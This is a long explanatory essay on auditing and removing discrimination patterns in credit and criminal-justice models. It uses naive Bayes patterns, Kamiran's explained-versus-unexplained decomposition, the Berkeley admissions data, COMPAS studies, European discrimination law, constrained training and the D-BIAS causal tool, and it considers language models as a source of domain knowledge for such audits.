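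They then used records on 856 students. In an earlier study, other researchers had prompted annotators to be biased against male students and asked them to predict who would pass an exam. The method predicted the actual exam results better than the other corrections they tried, but the other corrections looked better when judged by the annotators' predictions. A bank that has only its own biased records would have to judge the methods by those records and could choose the wrong one.

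Approval records alone cannot determine the probabilities in the rules. Suppose that 54 per cent of applicants from a poor neighbourhood got loans. Perhaps 60 per cent could repay and bias excluded a tenth of those who could, or 67.5 per cent could repay and bias excluded a fifth. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore rely on domain knowledge or on a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels, rather than trying to learn the bias and the classifier together. Even a sample may be too small. Only 149 of the students failed, which left few cases for estimating how often annotators had wrongly predicted a pass, and a version that assumed this never happened performed better.

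In *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, Kestel and Kern (2025) reviewed ways of combining logical rules with neural networks and found only four that explicitly aim to reduce bias. They observe that there is usually no clear case for choosing one notion of fairness, or one account of the bias, over another. In their view, the advantage of rules is that an organisation can add or remove one and compare the results before using a model.

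So this objection still relies on experts, but it changes when they contribute. Rules have advantages over case-by-case decisions about patterns, because one rule about the thirty-day branch can correct every entry that the branch's bookkeeping affected, and a colleague can read the rule and challenge it. But experts can only write rules about problems they have thought of, and a pattern report can prompt them to notice others. A bank could sensibly use a report to find what the experts had overlooked, add a rule, retrain the model and produce a new report.

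### Language models as a source of domain knowledge

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including much about lending, medicine and criminal justice. If a pattern report lacks only background knowledge, a language model might supply it faster and more cheaply than a credit officer.

Researchers have mostly tested this by asking language models for causal graphs. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) describes a method that uses a language model to help build such a graph, then traces every path from an attribute such as sex to an outcome such as income. The method adds up the direct and indirect effects and divides the total by the variance of the outcome to get one figure for the attribute's contribution. The researchers assess a graph partly by how many of its paths also appear in a graph known to be correct.

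The bank could learn a good deal from a reliable graph about how its data arose, and could use it to distinguish the two worlds in Hardt and colleagues' example. But if the graph shows that sex affects income through working hours, someone must still decide whether a lender may rely on income.

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models on a task that comes closer to replacing expert knowledge. Five models received the names of a protected attribute and the other variables, but no data, and had to place the variables in a standard diagram for analysing fairness. Each model gave 60 answers across 12 diagrams, for a total of 300, and an answer counted as exactly right only if every arrow matched the reference.

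The references come from people, however, and the researchers describe them as reviewed causal assumptions because variable names cannot identify a single true diagram. A high score on this test means that a model agrees with the reviewers. That could save an expert time on a routine dataset, but it would not show that a bank's branches define "default" differently, since the variable has the same name at each branch.

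The way researchers ask for a causal graph also affects the result. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026), one language model produced markedly different graphs depending on whether the researchers asked about variables in pairs, worked outwards step by step or requested the whole graph at once. Whole-graph reasoning gave better results, mostly because it merged several candidate graphs. Whenever the method failed in the fairness analysis, it found no effect of the protected attribute. In four runs, the attribute had no arrows at all.

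An auditor should worry about errors in that direction, because a false report of no effect gives nobody a reason to look further. But a credit officer who looked at the graph would probably notice that sex was not connected to any other variable. The experiment was also small, with one language model, three graphs of at most 20 variables and five runs, so it gives little idea of how often stronger systems would fail.

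Language models can have biases of their own. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, reviews several studies of this. One used about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities and found systematic disparities, though not always in the same direction. Another found that names associated with black women drew the least advantageous advice across 42 versions of a request. Instructions to avoid bias reduced disparities in simplified hiring tests but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. A language model assessing a discrimination pattern could therefore misjudge it because of the same biases that produced it. People can too, which is a reason to test both and trust neither by default.

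More direct evidence on auditing comes from a neighbouring field. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) sent AI agents to data brokers' websites to request personal data, as Californian law allows, and to look for designs that obstruct or manipulate users. The agents completed 81 per cent of the procedures for about 52 cents per broker. The researchers recommend using them for triage, meaning a first pass that shows where people should look.

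A bank could use a language model in the same way, to suggest which variables might be proxies and what to ask the branches. None of these studies tested whether a model can identify proxies in a lender's files or judge the entries in a pattern report, so the case for replacing the credit officer rests on evidence from related tasks.

Access to facts may matter more than ability. A language model's training data may show that postcodes often reveal race, and the published record used to train such models now includes the Obermeyer study. The model cannot account for one branch counting defaults after thirty days unless someone tells it or gives it the branch's manuals. With the manuals, it might find the discrepancy sooner than a person would. But some relevant facts are not in any manual, such as what staff say to applicants who never complete a form.

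### A narrower conclusion

The premise that domain experts know what is missing is too strong. It is more defensible to say that the people who create the records, use them or appear in them often know some of what is missing, and that a bank has to ask them. Outsiders with better data may know more, as in the health-spending case, and AI systems may come to supply a growing share of the general knowledge. The word "only" in Choi and colleagues' claim is therefore hard to defend if "domain expert" means a member of one profession.

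With that change, the argument still supports the useful conclusion that nobody should let a fairness tool repair a model without information from outside the data. It doesn't establish that experts must review patterns one at a time, because they can also state their assumptions before training. The premise that a report lets experts apply their knowledge concerns human performance, so only experiments can test it. Even an expert who knows every relevant fact about the bank's records may lack the moral authority to decide which differences the bank should accept.

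## How to judge whether a pattern should be removed

Suppose the bank's credit officer has reached the entry on part-time work, where disclosing that an applicant is a woman lowers her probability of approval from 50 to 38 per cent. To decide whether the bank should remove this pattern, the officer can work through five questions:

1. Does the difference exist among real applicants, or does it come from the model or from a handful of records?
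2. Does the sensitive attribute act through some other factor, such as income?
3. Is that factor relevant to the decision, or is it itself the result of discrimination?
4. Do the records capture the outcome equally well for every group?
5. Who gains and who loses if the pattern goes?

Asking the questions in this order saves effort, because nobody needs to debate the ethics of part-time work if the entry is based on only six files. But people may need to return to an earlier question after answering a later one. For example, part-time work may seem relevant only because it predicts a badly recorded outcome.

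### Is the difference real?

The score comes from a model's probabilities, so the officer should ask a developer for the raw counts. If the bank approved 38 per cent of 200 women who work part-time, the usual margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. With only 20 women, it is about 21 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The counts may also not match the model's estimates. Because of its independence assumption, naive Bayes counts much the same disadvantage twice if part-time work and low income usually go together. A developer can fit a less restrictive model and check whether the reported pattern still appears.

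An entry that fails this check can still do harm. In an audit of past decisions, the bank can learn very little from a coincidence in 20 files. But a model that has learned the coincidence will mark down every woman working part-time who applies. The developers should then correct the model, without needing to consider whether the difference is justified.

### Explained and unexplained differences

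If the difference is real, the expert looks for an explanatory factor, a variable that may legitimately account for it. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013), in *Quantifying Explainable Discrimination and Removing Illegal Discrimination in Automated Decision Making*, showed how to split a difference into a part that such a factor explains and a part that it doesn't. Take an imaginary university with two departments:

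| Department | Men applying | Men's admission rate | Women applying | Women's admission rate | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 80 | 60% | 20 | 50% | 55% |
| History | 20 | 30% | 80 | 20% | 25% |
| Both | 100 | 54% | 100 | 26% | |

The overall gap is 28 points. To find the explained part, Kamiran and colleagues imagine that each department admits men and women at the same rate, namely the average of its two actual rates. Men and women would then differ only in where they apply:

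explained difference = 0.55 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.18.

The choice of department therefore explains 18 points. The other 10 are unexplained, which matches the 10-point gap inside each department.

Kamiran and colleagues average men's and women's admission rates in each department because a department's overall rate can conceal discrimination. Engineering's overall rate is 58 per cent, partly because most of its applicants are men and it favours men. Using overall rates would shrink the unexplained part of the gap between men and women to 6.4 percentage points, even though both departments still favour men by 10 points.

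### Why should the choice of department count?

The best-known real case is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973. *D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) recounts that the university admitted 44 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, but that women had typically applied to more competitive departments. Those percentages cover the six largest departments, shown below. Across the whole graduate school, the university admitted 35 per cent of women.

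| Department | Men applying | Men's admission rate | Women applying | Women's admission rate | Women's share of refusals | Women's share of admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | 6% | 15% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | 4% | 5% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | 66% | 63% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | 47% | 49% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | 68% | 64% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | 47% | 52% |
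| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% | 46% | 32% |

More than half of the men applied to departments A and B, the easiest to enter, compared with 7 per cent of the women. By Kamiran and colleagues' method, the choice of department explains 17.8 percentage points, more than the whole 14.2-point gap in admission rates. The 3.6-point difference favours women, and almost all of it comes from department A.

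This calculation assumes that the choice of department is a legitimate explanation. The argument for this is that applicants choose for themselves, and that an admissions committee can't offer places it doesn't have. But the university decides how many places to fund in each department, and if it funds few in the fields that women prefer, the explanation excuses the committees but not the university. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, who published the original analysis in 1975, still thought women were disadvantaged, because upbringing and schooling had steered them towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

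The credit officer faces a similar problem with part-time work. The bank needs to predict whether applicants will repay, and it may be able to do that from their income without considering their working hours. A developer could check, separately for women and men, whether part-time workers default more often than full-time workers with the same income. If they do so only among men, working hours cannot justify a lower approval rate for women.

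Adding more factors is a poor substitute for this check, because an analyst who includes enough of them can explain away almost any difference. For example, a maternity-pay field would seem to explain much of a gap between men and women because it closely tracks sex.

### Fair and unfair causal paths

Experts can ask the same question about paths in a causal diagram. At Berkeley, the direct path is an arrow from sex to admission, and the indirect path runs from sex to admission through department. Ghai and Mueller's tool infers a diagram from the data, lets users correct it, and finds every path from the sensitive attribute to the outcome. Users decide which paths are unfair and delete or weaken the arrows responsible. Weakening an arrow, for example by 35 per cent, might suit a factor that seems partly legitimate.

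Ghai and Mueller consider a direct path "certainly unfair" and an indirect one fair or unfair depending on the case. But whether a path looks direct depends on which variables the dataset includes. Without the department column, the Berkeley data would seem to show a direct effect of sex on admission.

The same difficulty affects estimates of racial bias in COMPAS scores. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law article, estimates that Black defendants receive risk scores 12 to 19 per cent higher than other people with similar characteristics, including criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. Its three methods, including matching similar people, all give estimates in that range.

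But *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012) does not list race among the inputs to that state's version of the recidivism scale. If Florida's version is similar, the apparent direct effect of race must work through something missing from the researchers' data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that, according to the company behind COMPAS, the public data lack several of the risk factors COMPAS uses.

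An expert who accepts those missing factors as legitimate will think the estimate too high, but one who believes that police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour will think it too low, because comparing people with equal criminal histories treats the effect of those extra arrests as fair.

Researchers also disagree about indirect paths. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) lets the analyst name "resolving" variables, whose influence the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. The choice of department could be one. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus et al., 2017) instead defines a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with all the consequences of that difference. By this standard, a woman rejected by a crowded department could have a complaint if, as a man, she would have applied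 to one that was easier to get into. A causal diagram can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what a university owes its applicants.

### How the law treats the same question

European law is stricter about direct than indirect discrimination. With some exceptions, a defendant cannot justify direct discrimination by showing that the protected characteristic predicts the outcome. In the 2011 Test-Achats case, the European Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data.

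A neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group is lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The court developed this test in the 1986 Bilka-Kaufhaus case. A German department store had excluded many part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. The court required the store to show that the exclusion was an appropriate and necessary way to meet a real business need.

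Necessity is a stricter requirement than relevance. Working hours may well predict default, but the bank doesn't need to use them if income predicts default equally well and disadvantages fewer women.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) proposes conditional demographic disparity as a statistic for such cases. Demographic disparity is a group's share of the people refused minus its share of the people accepted. In Berkeley's six departments, women made up 46 per cent of refusals and 32 per cent of admissions, a disparity of 14 points. The conditional version calculates the disparity within each department and averages the results, weighted by number of applicants. Women are over-represented among refusals only in departments C and E, and the weighted average is −2 points.

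Wachter and colleagues want courts to have this statistic as standard evidence, and they leave judges to decide what is unlawful. Somebody still has to decide whether to compare applicants within departments or across the whole university, so using the statistic requires a judgment about legitimacy.

In European discrimination cases, once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove that none occurred. A bank could treat uncertain patterns similarly and remove any that nobody can give a documented reason for keeping.

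### Does the outcome mean the same for everyone?

A factor can seem relevant because it predicts mistakes in the records. The health-spending case showed that a poor measure of the outcome can matter a great deal. In criminal justice, the recorded outcome is often rearrest, and a model may amplify any bias in it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* reports that Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score in the COMPAS data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a standard model trained on those data. It attributes the increase to training the model for accuracy on a biased outcome, which leads the model to treat traits associated with being Black as signs of risk.

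The increase alone is weak evidence that the outcome is biased. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another are in fact high-risk, and a model's only input is each person's group. The model is most accurate if it labels everyone in the first group high-risk and nobody in the second. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers can therefore magnify a difference even when every record is correct.

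An expert can get better evidence from a second measure with different weaknesses. Police find many drug offences by looking for them, but they usually learn of burglaries from the victims. If a difference between groups appears in drug arrests but not in burglary arrests, it may reflect policing more than behaviour.

Time spent in jail during follow-up can also distort the records. Lansing counted rearrests over two years of probation, but some people spent part of that time in jail, and the data did not show how much. A group that spent longer in jail would have had fewer opportunities to reoffend, so its rearrest rate would look too low.

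### Who gains and who loses?

The imaginary university has 80 places. If it admits 55 per cent of all engineering applicants and 25 per cent of all history applicants, five places go from men to women. The overall gap between men's and women's admission rates is then 18 percentage points, and the choice of department explains all of it.

To close that gap as well without adding places, the university could admit 64 per cent of women and 46 per cent of men in engineering, and 34 per cent of women and 16 per cent of men in history. Women would gain nine more places, but in each department a man's chance of admission would be 18 percentage points lower than a woman's. Kamiran and colleagues regard this as reverse discrimination and want to remove only the unexplained part. Someone who believes that discrimination shaped women's choice of department could reasonably accept the unequal rates as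 a remedy.

A bank has more freedom, because it can approve more women without refusing any men. The bank and the extra borrowers both gain if the loans are repaid, but when borrowers default, the bank loses money and their credit records get worse. The officer therefore needs an estimate of how many would repay.

### Three patterns from COMPAS

Choi et al. and Selvam et al. report three patterns from searches of COMPAS data but don't judge whether they are unfair. The published scores don't show the direction of each change, so an expert would need to find out whether disclosure helped or hurt.

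The expert would also need to know what the models predict. *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a datasheet for the dataset, lists a person's COMPAS score and whether they reoffended as possible targets. Choi and colleagues describe the data as a source for predicting recidivism. However, the facts in their patterns match the columns of a raw file hosted by Baselight, which contains COMPAS scores, marital status and supervision level but no later offences. Their models therefore probably predict the COMPAS score. If so, the patterns describe how the software rates people but cannot show whether its ratings are right.

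The pattern "married and over 30, with nothing else known" has a score of 0.19 and covers about 1,600 records, so the score is unlikely to result from a small sample. Disclosing these two facts presumably makes a low-risk rating more likely.

The expert should compare married and unmarried people of the same age. New York's recidivism scale uses age as an input but not marital status, so marital status may only be a proxy for age. If the model does predict rearrest, the type of offence matters too. In New York, police rearrested 15.9 per cent of people on probation for traffic offences, mostly drink-driving, compared with 40.9 per cent of people on probation for other crimes.

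One expert might keep the pattern because older people are less likely to reoffend. Lansing found that rearrest became less common with age, and that the New York scale still substantially overestimated it for people in their mid-forties and older. Another expert might object that nobody chooses their age, and that young people who would never reoffend are rated as riskier because of their group's average. They might also disagree about the effect of removal. If only this group's ratings changed, about 150 records would have to lose a low-risk rating to bring the score down to 0.1, and nobody else would benefit.

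**White, married, female and over 30, when the person is on probation and pretrial** is the high-scoring pattern that covers only about ten records. Those records may belong to fewer people, because the raw file seems to have several rows per person. The dataset has 48,834 records but, according to the datasheet, only 18,610 individuals.

The expert should find the actual records. Even if there are ten separate people and five have low-risk ratings, the true rate of low-risk ratings could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. A probation officer could explain whether "probation" and "pretrial" appear together because someone faces a new charge while on probation or because of a clerical error. The expert should also check the race entries, since the datasheet doesn't show whether people reported their own race.

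One expert could reasonably dismiss this entry as a product of naive Bayes. Another could reply that the model multiplies the odds by the same factor for every white person, so the entry may point to a much wider problem. Estimates of racial bias in COMPAS scores give that view some support. The two experts could agree to disregard these ten records and still disagree about the factor for race.

**Not married, when the recommended supervision level is low to medium.** Selvam and colleagues found that the difference in prediction for this pattern stays above 0.1 whatever else the model learns about the person. In New York, COMPAS calculates the recommended supervision level from its own recidivism and violence scores. If Florida does the same and the model predicts a COMPAS score, the level partly restates the outcome and can't serve as an independent explanation. The expert has to find out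 how the county sets the level and whether officers often change it. In Lansing's study, officers overrode only 1 per cent of recommendations.

An expert who wants the pattern removed could point out that New York's scale works without marital status. American lending law forbids discrimination on that ground, although it doesn't apply to criminal courts. A colleague might think removal premature, because unmarried people tend to be younger and the model's only information about age may be whether someone is over 30. If the model used exact ages, the difference might disappear. The colleague would then be defending the use of age, which the first expert might accept or find just as objectionable.

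### Who sets the threshold?

Whether an expert sees any of these entries depends on the threshold δ. Choi and colleagues tested values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and used 0.2 in their small example, but they don't argue that any of these values separates fair from unfair.

The 80 per cent rule, an established benchmark from American employment guidelines of 1978, treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the majority group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. No single δ reproduces it, because the gap the rule allows depends on the majority group's rate. If a bank approves 50 per cent of men, the rule allows a gap of 10 points, but if it approves 10 per cent, the rule allows only 2. A gap can also fail the rule without being a pattern at δ = 0.1. If a model approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and the groups are equal in size, the women's rate is only 67 per cent of the men's,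 but each group's score is 0.1, which does not exceed δ.

Applying the rule to the unfavourable outcome can also change the answer. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* compares the 80 per cent standard with a ratio of 0.48, meaning Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be high-risk. If 40 per cent of Black defendants and 19 per cent of others were high-risk, the ratio of their low-risk rates would be 0.74, which fails the standard, but with 20 and 10 per cent it would be 0.89, which passes.

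Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the EU's AI Act also gives no specific guidance on what type or degree of unequal treatment is unacceptable. They think the technical standards meant to accompany the act are unlikely to settle every such question, which leaves much of the decision to the organisations that develop and use AI.

The developer who runs the search may be the one who chooses δ, and a higher value is tempting because it shortens the report. Using two thresholds would be safer. A low one would select entries for review, and the developer could set it based on the amount of data and the reviewers' time.

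The other threshold would be the largest unexplained difference the bank would tolerate. It depends on how much harm a wrong decision does, so a court should tolerate less in a jail sentence than a bank does in a credit-card limit. It also depends on the law, since a tolerance of 10 points has no legal basis where the law forbids any use of the attribute. The bank's managers should set this threshold with advice from lawyers and people the model affects, before anyone sees the report, so that nobody can choose a number to exclude an awkward entry.

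## Removing the chosen patterns

Once the credit officer has marked patterns in the report for removal, the developers have to learn the model's probabilities from the bank's records again, this time with a restriction. They can't delete a pattern directly, because it is a consequence of those probabilities.

### From a pattern to a constraint

Ordinary training picks the probabilities that make the records most likely. In the lending model, 40 of the 200 approved applicants are women, so the best-fitting value of P(woman | approved) is 0.20. Choi and colleagues keep this aim but add a condition for each unwanted pattern.

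Let r_y be the odds of refusal for someone with known facts y, and let r_x be the factor by which disclosing x multiplies those odds. The probability of approval is 1 / (1 + r_y) before disclosure and 1 / (1 + r_x r_y) after it. The two differ by at most δ exactly when

((1 − δ)/δ) r_x r_y − ((1 + δ)/δ) r_y − r_x r_y² ≤ 1

((1 − δ)/δ) r_y − ((1 + δ)/δ) r_x r_y − r_x r_y² ≤ 1.

The first inequality limits how much disclosure can harm the applicant, and the second limits how much it can help. For a woman who owns a home, r_x is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and r_y is 80/140 = 0.571. With δ = 0.2, the left side of the first inequality is 1.47, so the current model violates it.

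In naive Bayes, r_x and r_y are products and quotients of the model's probabilities. Training with these conditions is therefore a signomial program, an optimisation problem made of sums of products of powers, in which some terms may be negative. Standard software can solve it efficiently, but the solution is only locally optimal, meaning no small change would improve it. Two runs with different starting points could in principle produce different models from the same expert's request.

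Writing a constraint for each of the 23 billion possible patterns in the German credit data would be hopeless. Choi and colleagues instead add constraints gradually:

1. Learn the best-fitting probabilities that satisfy the constraints so far. In the first round there are none.
2. Search the resulting model for its top-ranked patterns.
3. If there are any, add their constraints and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

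### Three constraints for 2,695 patterns

The naive Bayes model of COMPAS had 2,695 discrimination patterns at δ = 0.1. When Choi and colleagues added a constraint for only the highest-scoring pattern in each round, three constraints removed all of them. On the Adult and German data, the same procedure removed more than a million patterns with between a few dozen and a few thousand constraints. Lower thresholds tended to need more rounds, and ranking patterns by discrimination score was not consistently faster or slower than ranking them by divergence score.

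They measured the loss of fit with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data. A value closer to zero means a better fit. The last row shows a model that makes the sensitive attributes independent of the decision.

| Model | COMPAS | Adult | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | −207,055 | −226,375 | −12,630 |
| Patterns removed (δ = 0.1) | −207,395 | −228,763 | −12,635 |
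| Sensitive attributes independent | −208,639 | −232,180 | −12,649 |

On COMPAS, removing the patterns lost 340 points, while enforcing independence lost 1,584. On Adult, the losses were 2,388 and 5,805. Removing the patterns loses less partly because it is a looser requirement. Independence reduces every discrimination score to zero, while the constrained model may keep scores of up to 0.1.

Choi and colleagues also compared their method's accuracy on complete records with that of two other repairs. One trains a separate naive Bayes model for each group, with statistical parity as the goal, and the other trains a single model on data repaired by Feldman and colleagues' method.

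| Model | COMPAS | Adult | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.880 | 0.811 | 0.690 |
| Separate models | 0.875 | 0.759 | 0.679 |
| Repaired data | 0.878 | 0.325 | 0.688 |
| Patterns removed | 0.879 | 0.827 | 0.696 |

Removing patterns gave the best accuracy of the three repairs on every dataset, and on two datasets it beat the unconstrained model. But the models it was compared with were weak. About three quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be right far more often than the model trained on repaired data. In the German data, 70 per cent of applicants are good risks, so approving everyone would be slightly more accurate than any of the four models. Removing patterns improved accuracy there by six people in 1,000.

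### Removing one pattern changes the others

These experiments did not test what happens when an expert wants to keep some patterns, and the small lending model shows why that is difficult.

At δ = 0.2, the model's only pattern is the one for women who own homes. Raising P(woman | approved) from 0.20 to about 0.221, with everything else fixed, lowers that pattern's score to 0.2. As a side effect, the score for women about whom nothing else is known changes from −0.109 to −0.100. The table shows all nine of the model's patterns at δ = 0.1. The last column gives their scores if the developers use this lower threshold and reduce the homeowner pattern's score to 0.1.

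| Disclosed | Known facts | Original Δ | Homeowner pattern reduced to 0.2 | Homeowner pattern reduced to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Homeowner | −0.225 | −0.200 | −0.100 |
| Woman | Long-standing customer | −0.189 | −0.172 | −0.094 |
| Woman | Homeowner, long-standing | −0.172 | −0.150 | −0.068 |
| Woman | Homeowner, new customer | −0.167 | −0.152 | −0.085 |
| Man | Long-standing customer | +0.116 | +0.109 | +0.072 |
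| Man | Homeowner, new customer | +0.111 | +0.104 | +0.068 |
| Woman | None | −0.109 | −0.100 | −0.058 |
| Man | Homeowner | +0.100 | +0.095 | +0.065 |
| Woman | Not a homeowner, long-standing | −0.100 | −0.092 | −0.054 |

One constraint has removed all nine patterns, just as three constraints dealt with 2,695 patterns on COMPAS. This is convenient for someone who wants to remove every pattern, but it is a problem if the credit officer thinks the difference among long-standing customers has a good explanation and wants to remove only the one among homeowners. Naive Bayes multiplies a woman's odds of approval by the same factor in both groups, so weakening the factor for homeowners weakens it for everyone.

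The developers could try adding a constraint that protects the entry for long-standing customers. If the factor for women then stays at 0.4, the homeowner score can fall to 0.1 only if the model changes its estimated probability of approval for homeowners in general from 64 per cent to about 92 or 18 per cent. The expert would get the requested list of patterns, but the model's estimates for homeowners would be badly wrong.

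The optimisation also determines which probabilities change. If the bank had 1,000 files that matched the lending model exactly, the best-fitting way to meet the 0.2 threshold would be to raise the share of women among approved applicants to about 0.220 and lower their share among refused applicants from 0.5 to 0.497. The choice hardly matters here, but it matters more when a pattern discloses several attributes at once, such as sex and marital status. The constraint limits only their combined effect, so the optimisation may weaken the factor for marital status because that fits the records better, even if the expert objected to the factor for sex. That expert should ask for a constraint on sex alone.

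The loop also depends on patterns that an expert might reasonably reject. The highest-scoring pattern in the original COMPAS model, about white married women over 30, covers only about ten records and was presumably the first of the three constraints. If an expert had rejected it as a statistical accident, the loop would have started from a different pattern, and three constraints might not have been enough.

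The loop currently stops when no patterns remain. With an expert involved, it would have to stop once the expert has accepted every remaining pattern. The expert would also need to recheck the list after each round, because a pattern they wanted to keep could have disappeared.

### What a more flexible model would allow

In a probabilistic circuit, the effect of sex can differ between homeowners and other people. Bringing the homeowner pattern down to 0.1 would then require approving about 12 more women homeowners per 1,000 applicants. The score for women who don't own homes could stay at 0.045, whereas the naive Bayes correction in the last column of the table would cut it to 0.025.

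Some spillover would remain even in a perfectly flexible model. Women homeowners count toward the score for women as a whole, so approving more of them would reduce that score from 0.109 to about 0.093. Changing how a model treats one group also changes the average for every larger group that contains it, unless the model makes an opposite change elsewhere.

Karanam, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Human-Allied Learning of Probabilistic Circuits*, provide much of the necessary method. They let experts state knowledge as constraints on a circuit's probabilities. In their running example, which predicts diabetes in pregnancy, an expert might say that body mass index is independent of age only among patients who have the condition. A statement that sex makes no difference to approval among homeowners has the same form. It requires

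P(d | woman, homeowner) = P(d | homeowner),

which is a discrimination score of zero in one context. Their framework also accepts inequalities, so a developer could allow a difference of up to δ.

To train the circuit, Karanam and colleagues subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood whenever the model violates a constraint, then increase the penalty until the violations disappear or the algorithm reaches its maximum number of attempts. If two experts make incompatible demands, the method looks for the compromise that comes closest to satisfying both. A bank would want to know when this happens, because neither expert would have got what they asked for.

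That work is meant to make circuits more accurate when data are scarce, not to carry out an expert's decisions about discrimination patterns. Selvam and colleagues and Choi both describe learning fair circuits by eliminating patterns as a promising future direction. The later Arizona State project penalises high-scoring patterns in general, without having an expert choose among them. Removing the patterns an expert picks is therefore technically plausible for circuits, but none of these works tests it.

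### D-BIAS: changing the causes

With Ghai and Mueller's tool, D-BIAS, users instead decide which arrows in a causal diagram are unfair. After they delete or weaken those arrows, D-BIAS produces a new dataset on which developers can train any model.

D-BIAS treats each variable as a weighted sum of its causes. If the user weakens an arrow by 35 per cent, the tool keeps 65 per cent of that cause's influence and replaces the rest with the influence of a random value drawn from a similar distribution. If the user deletes the arrow, the random value replaces the cause entirely. The tool recalculates the variable at the end of the arrow and everything that depends on it, and copies the other columns unchanged. Finally, it rescales the new values so that, for example, about as many people get jobs as before.

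Ghai and Mueller demonstrate this on 3,000 people from Adult, of whom 31 per cent of the men and 12 per cent of the women earned more than $50,000. They deleted the arrows from sex to marital status, type of employer and weekly hours, but kept the arrow from hours to income because they considered higher pay for longer hours socially desirable. The gap between men and women fell from 19 to 6 percentage points. When they only weakened the arrows to type of employer and hours, by 25 and 75 per cent, the gap was 9 points.

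A user can therefore reject one route from sex to income and accept another, which naive Bayes patterns don't allow. But an arrow applies to everyone in the data, so the user can't delete the effect of sex on hours for homeowners alone.

The method also changes facts about people. In a synthetic hiring dataset, deleting the arrow from sex to choice of degree raised the number of women with computer science degrees from 135 to 389 and lowered the number of men from 799 to 545. A credit officer would want to check that such invented records were plausible. In *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), domain experts checked a different kind of generated data, meant to make up for the under-representation of some groups. They reported slightly elevated mental demand, effort and frustration, and one asked for a statistical tool to flag problematic records.

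The next table gives Ghai and Mueller's results for three datasets. The first figure in each cell comes from leaving out the sensitive attribute, and the second from the data that D-BIAS produced. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Measure | Synthetic hiring (sex) | Adult (sex) | COMPAS (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% → 77% | 82% → 75% | 67% → 63% |
| Gap in favourable outcomes | 11.1 → 1.7 | 19.3 → 6.2 | 12.1 → 11.1 |
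| Gap in false negative rates | 14.3 → 1.4 | 18.0 → 2.3 | 23.1 → 0.7 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 6.8 → 3.6 | 22.5 → 1.9 | 16.9 → 1.6 |
| Gap in accuracy | 4.1 → 3.0 | 14.4 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.4 |
| Distortion of the data | 0% → 6% | 0% → 12% | 0% → 13% |

The COMPAS column is odd. The gap in recorded reoffending barely changed, yet the gaps in error rates almost disappeared.

Age probably explains the first result. White defendants in the data were older on average, and the tool had inferred an arrow between age and race. Ghai and Mueller considered this arrow a mistake and removed it while correcting the diagram, before the stage at which deletions alter the data. The ages therefore stayed the same and could still carry information about race.

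The small gaps in error rates may have an artificial cause. D-BIAS adds randomness to a variable only if the user has changed an arrow leading into it. On COMPAS, the user changed the arrows leading into prior offences and charge degree but not reoffending, so the tool recalculated reoffending from its causes without adding randomness. These outcomes would be much easier to predict than real ones, and if a classifier makes few errors for anyone, the gap between groups will be small. The paper states that it measures accuracy against the original outcomes, but doesn't state which outcomes it uses for the error gaps. If it used the recalculated ones, the gaps are poor evidence of how the model's errors would differ between groups of real defendants.

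For their user study, Ghai and Mueller recruited ten unpaid volunteers, eight graduate students and two software engineers. Most had studied computer science, and most knew little about algorithmic fairness. After a tutorial, each used D-BIAS and an automatic tool, in random order, to find and reduce bias in the Adult dataset. All ten also correctly completed five D-BIAS tasks with verifiable answers, such as identifying proxies.

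The automatic tool was a mock-up with a button for removing bias. After a short delay, it displayed the results that D-BIAS achieves when the user deletes every unfair arrow, so that differences in performance would not influence the comparison. In a 13-question survey, participants rated D-BIAS higher for trust, accountability and interpretability, but found it less usable and more demanding. All the differences were statistically significant.

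This is reasonable evidence that computer scientists like having control over such a tool. It isn't evidence that they used the control well, because the study did not compare the fairness of their datasets with that of datasets produced by a real automatic method. The study also did not include experts on pay or employment, who might have disagreed about which arrows were unfair. The accountability questions, such as whether the system or the participant deserved the credit or blame for reducing bias, measured how responsible participants felt.

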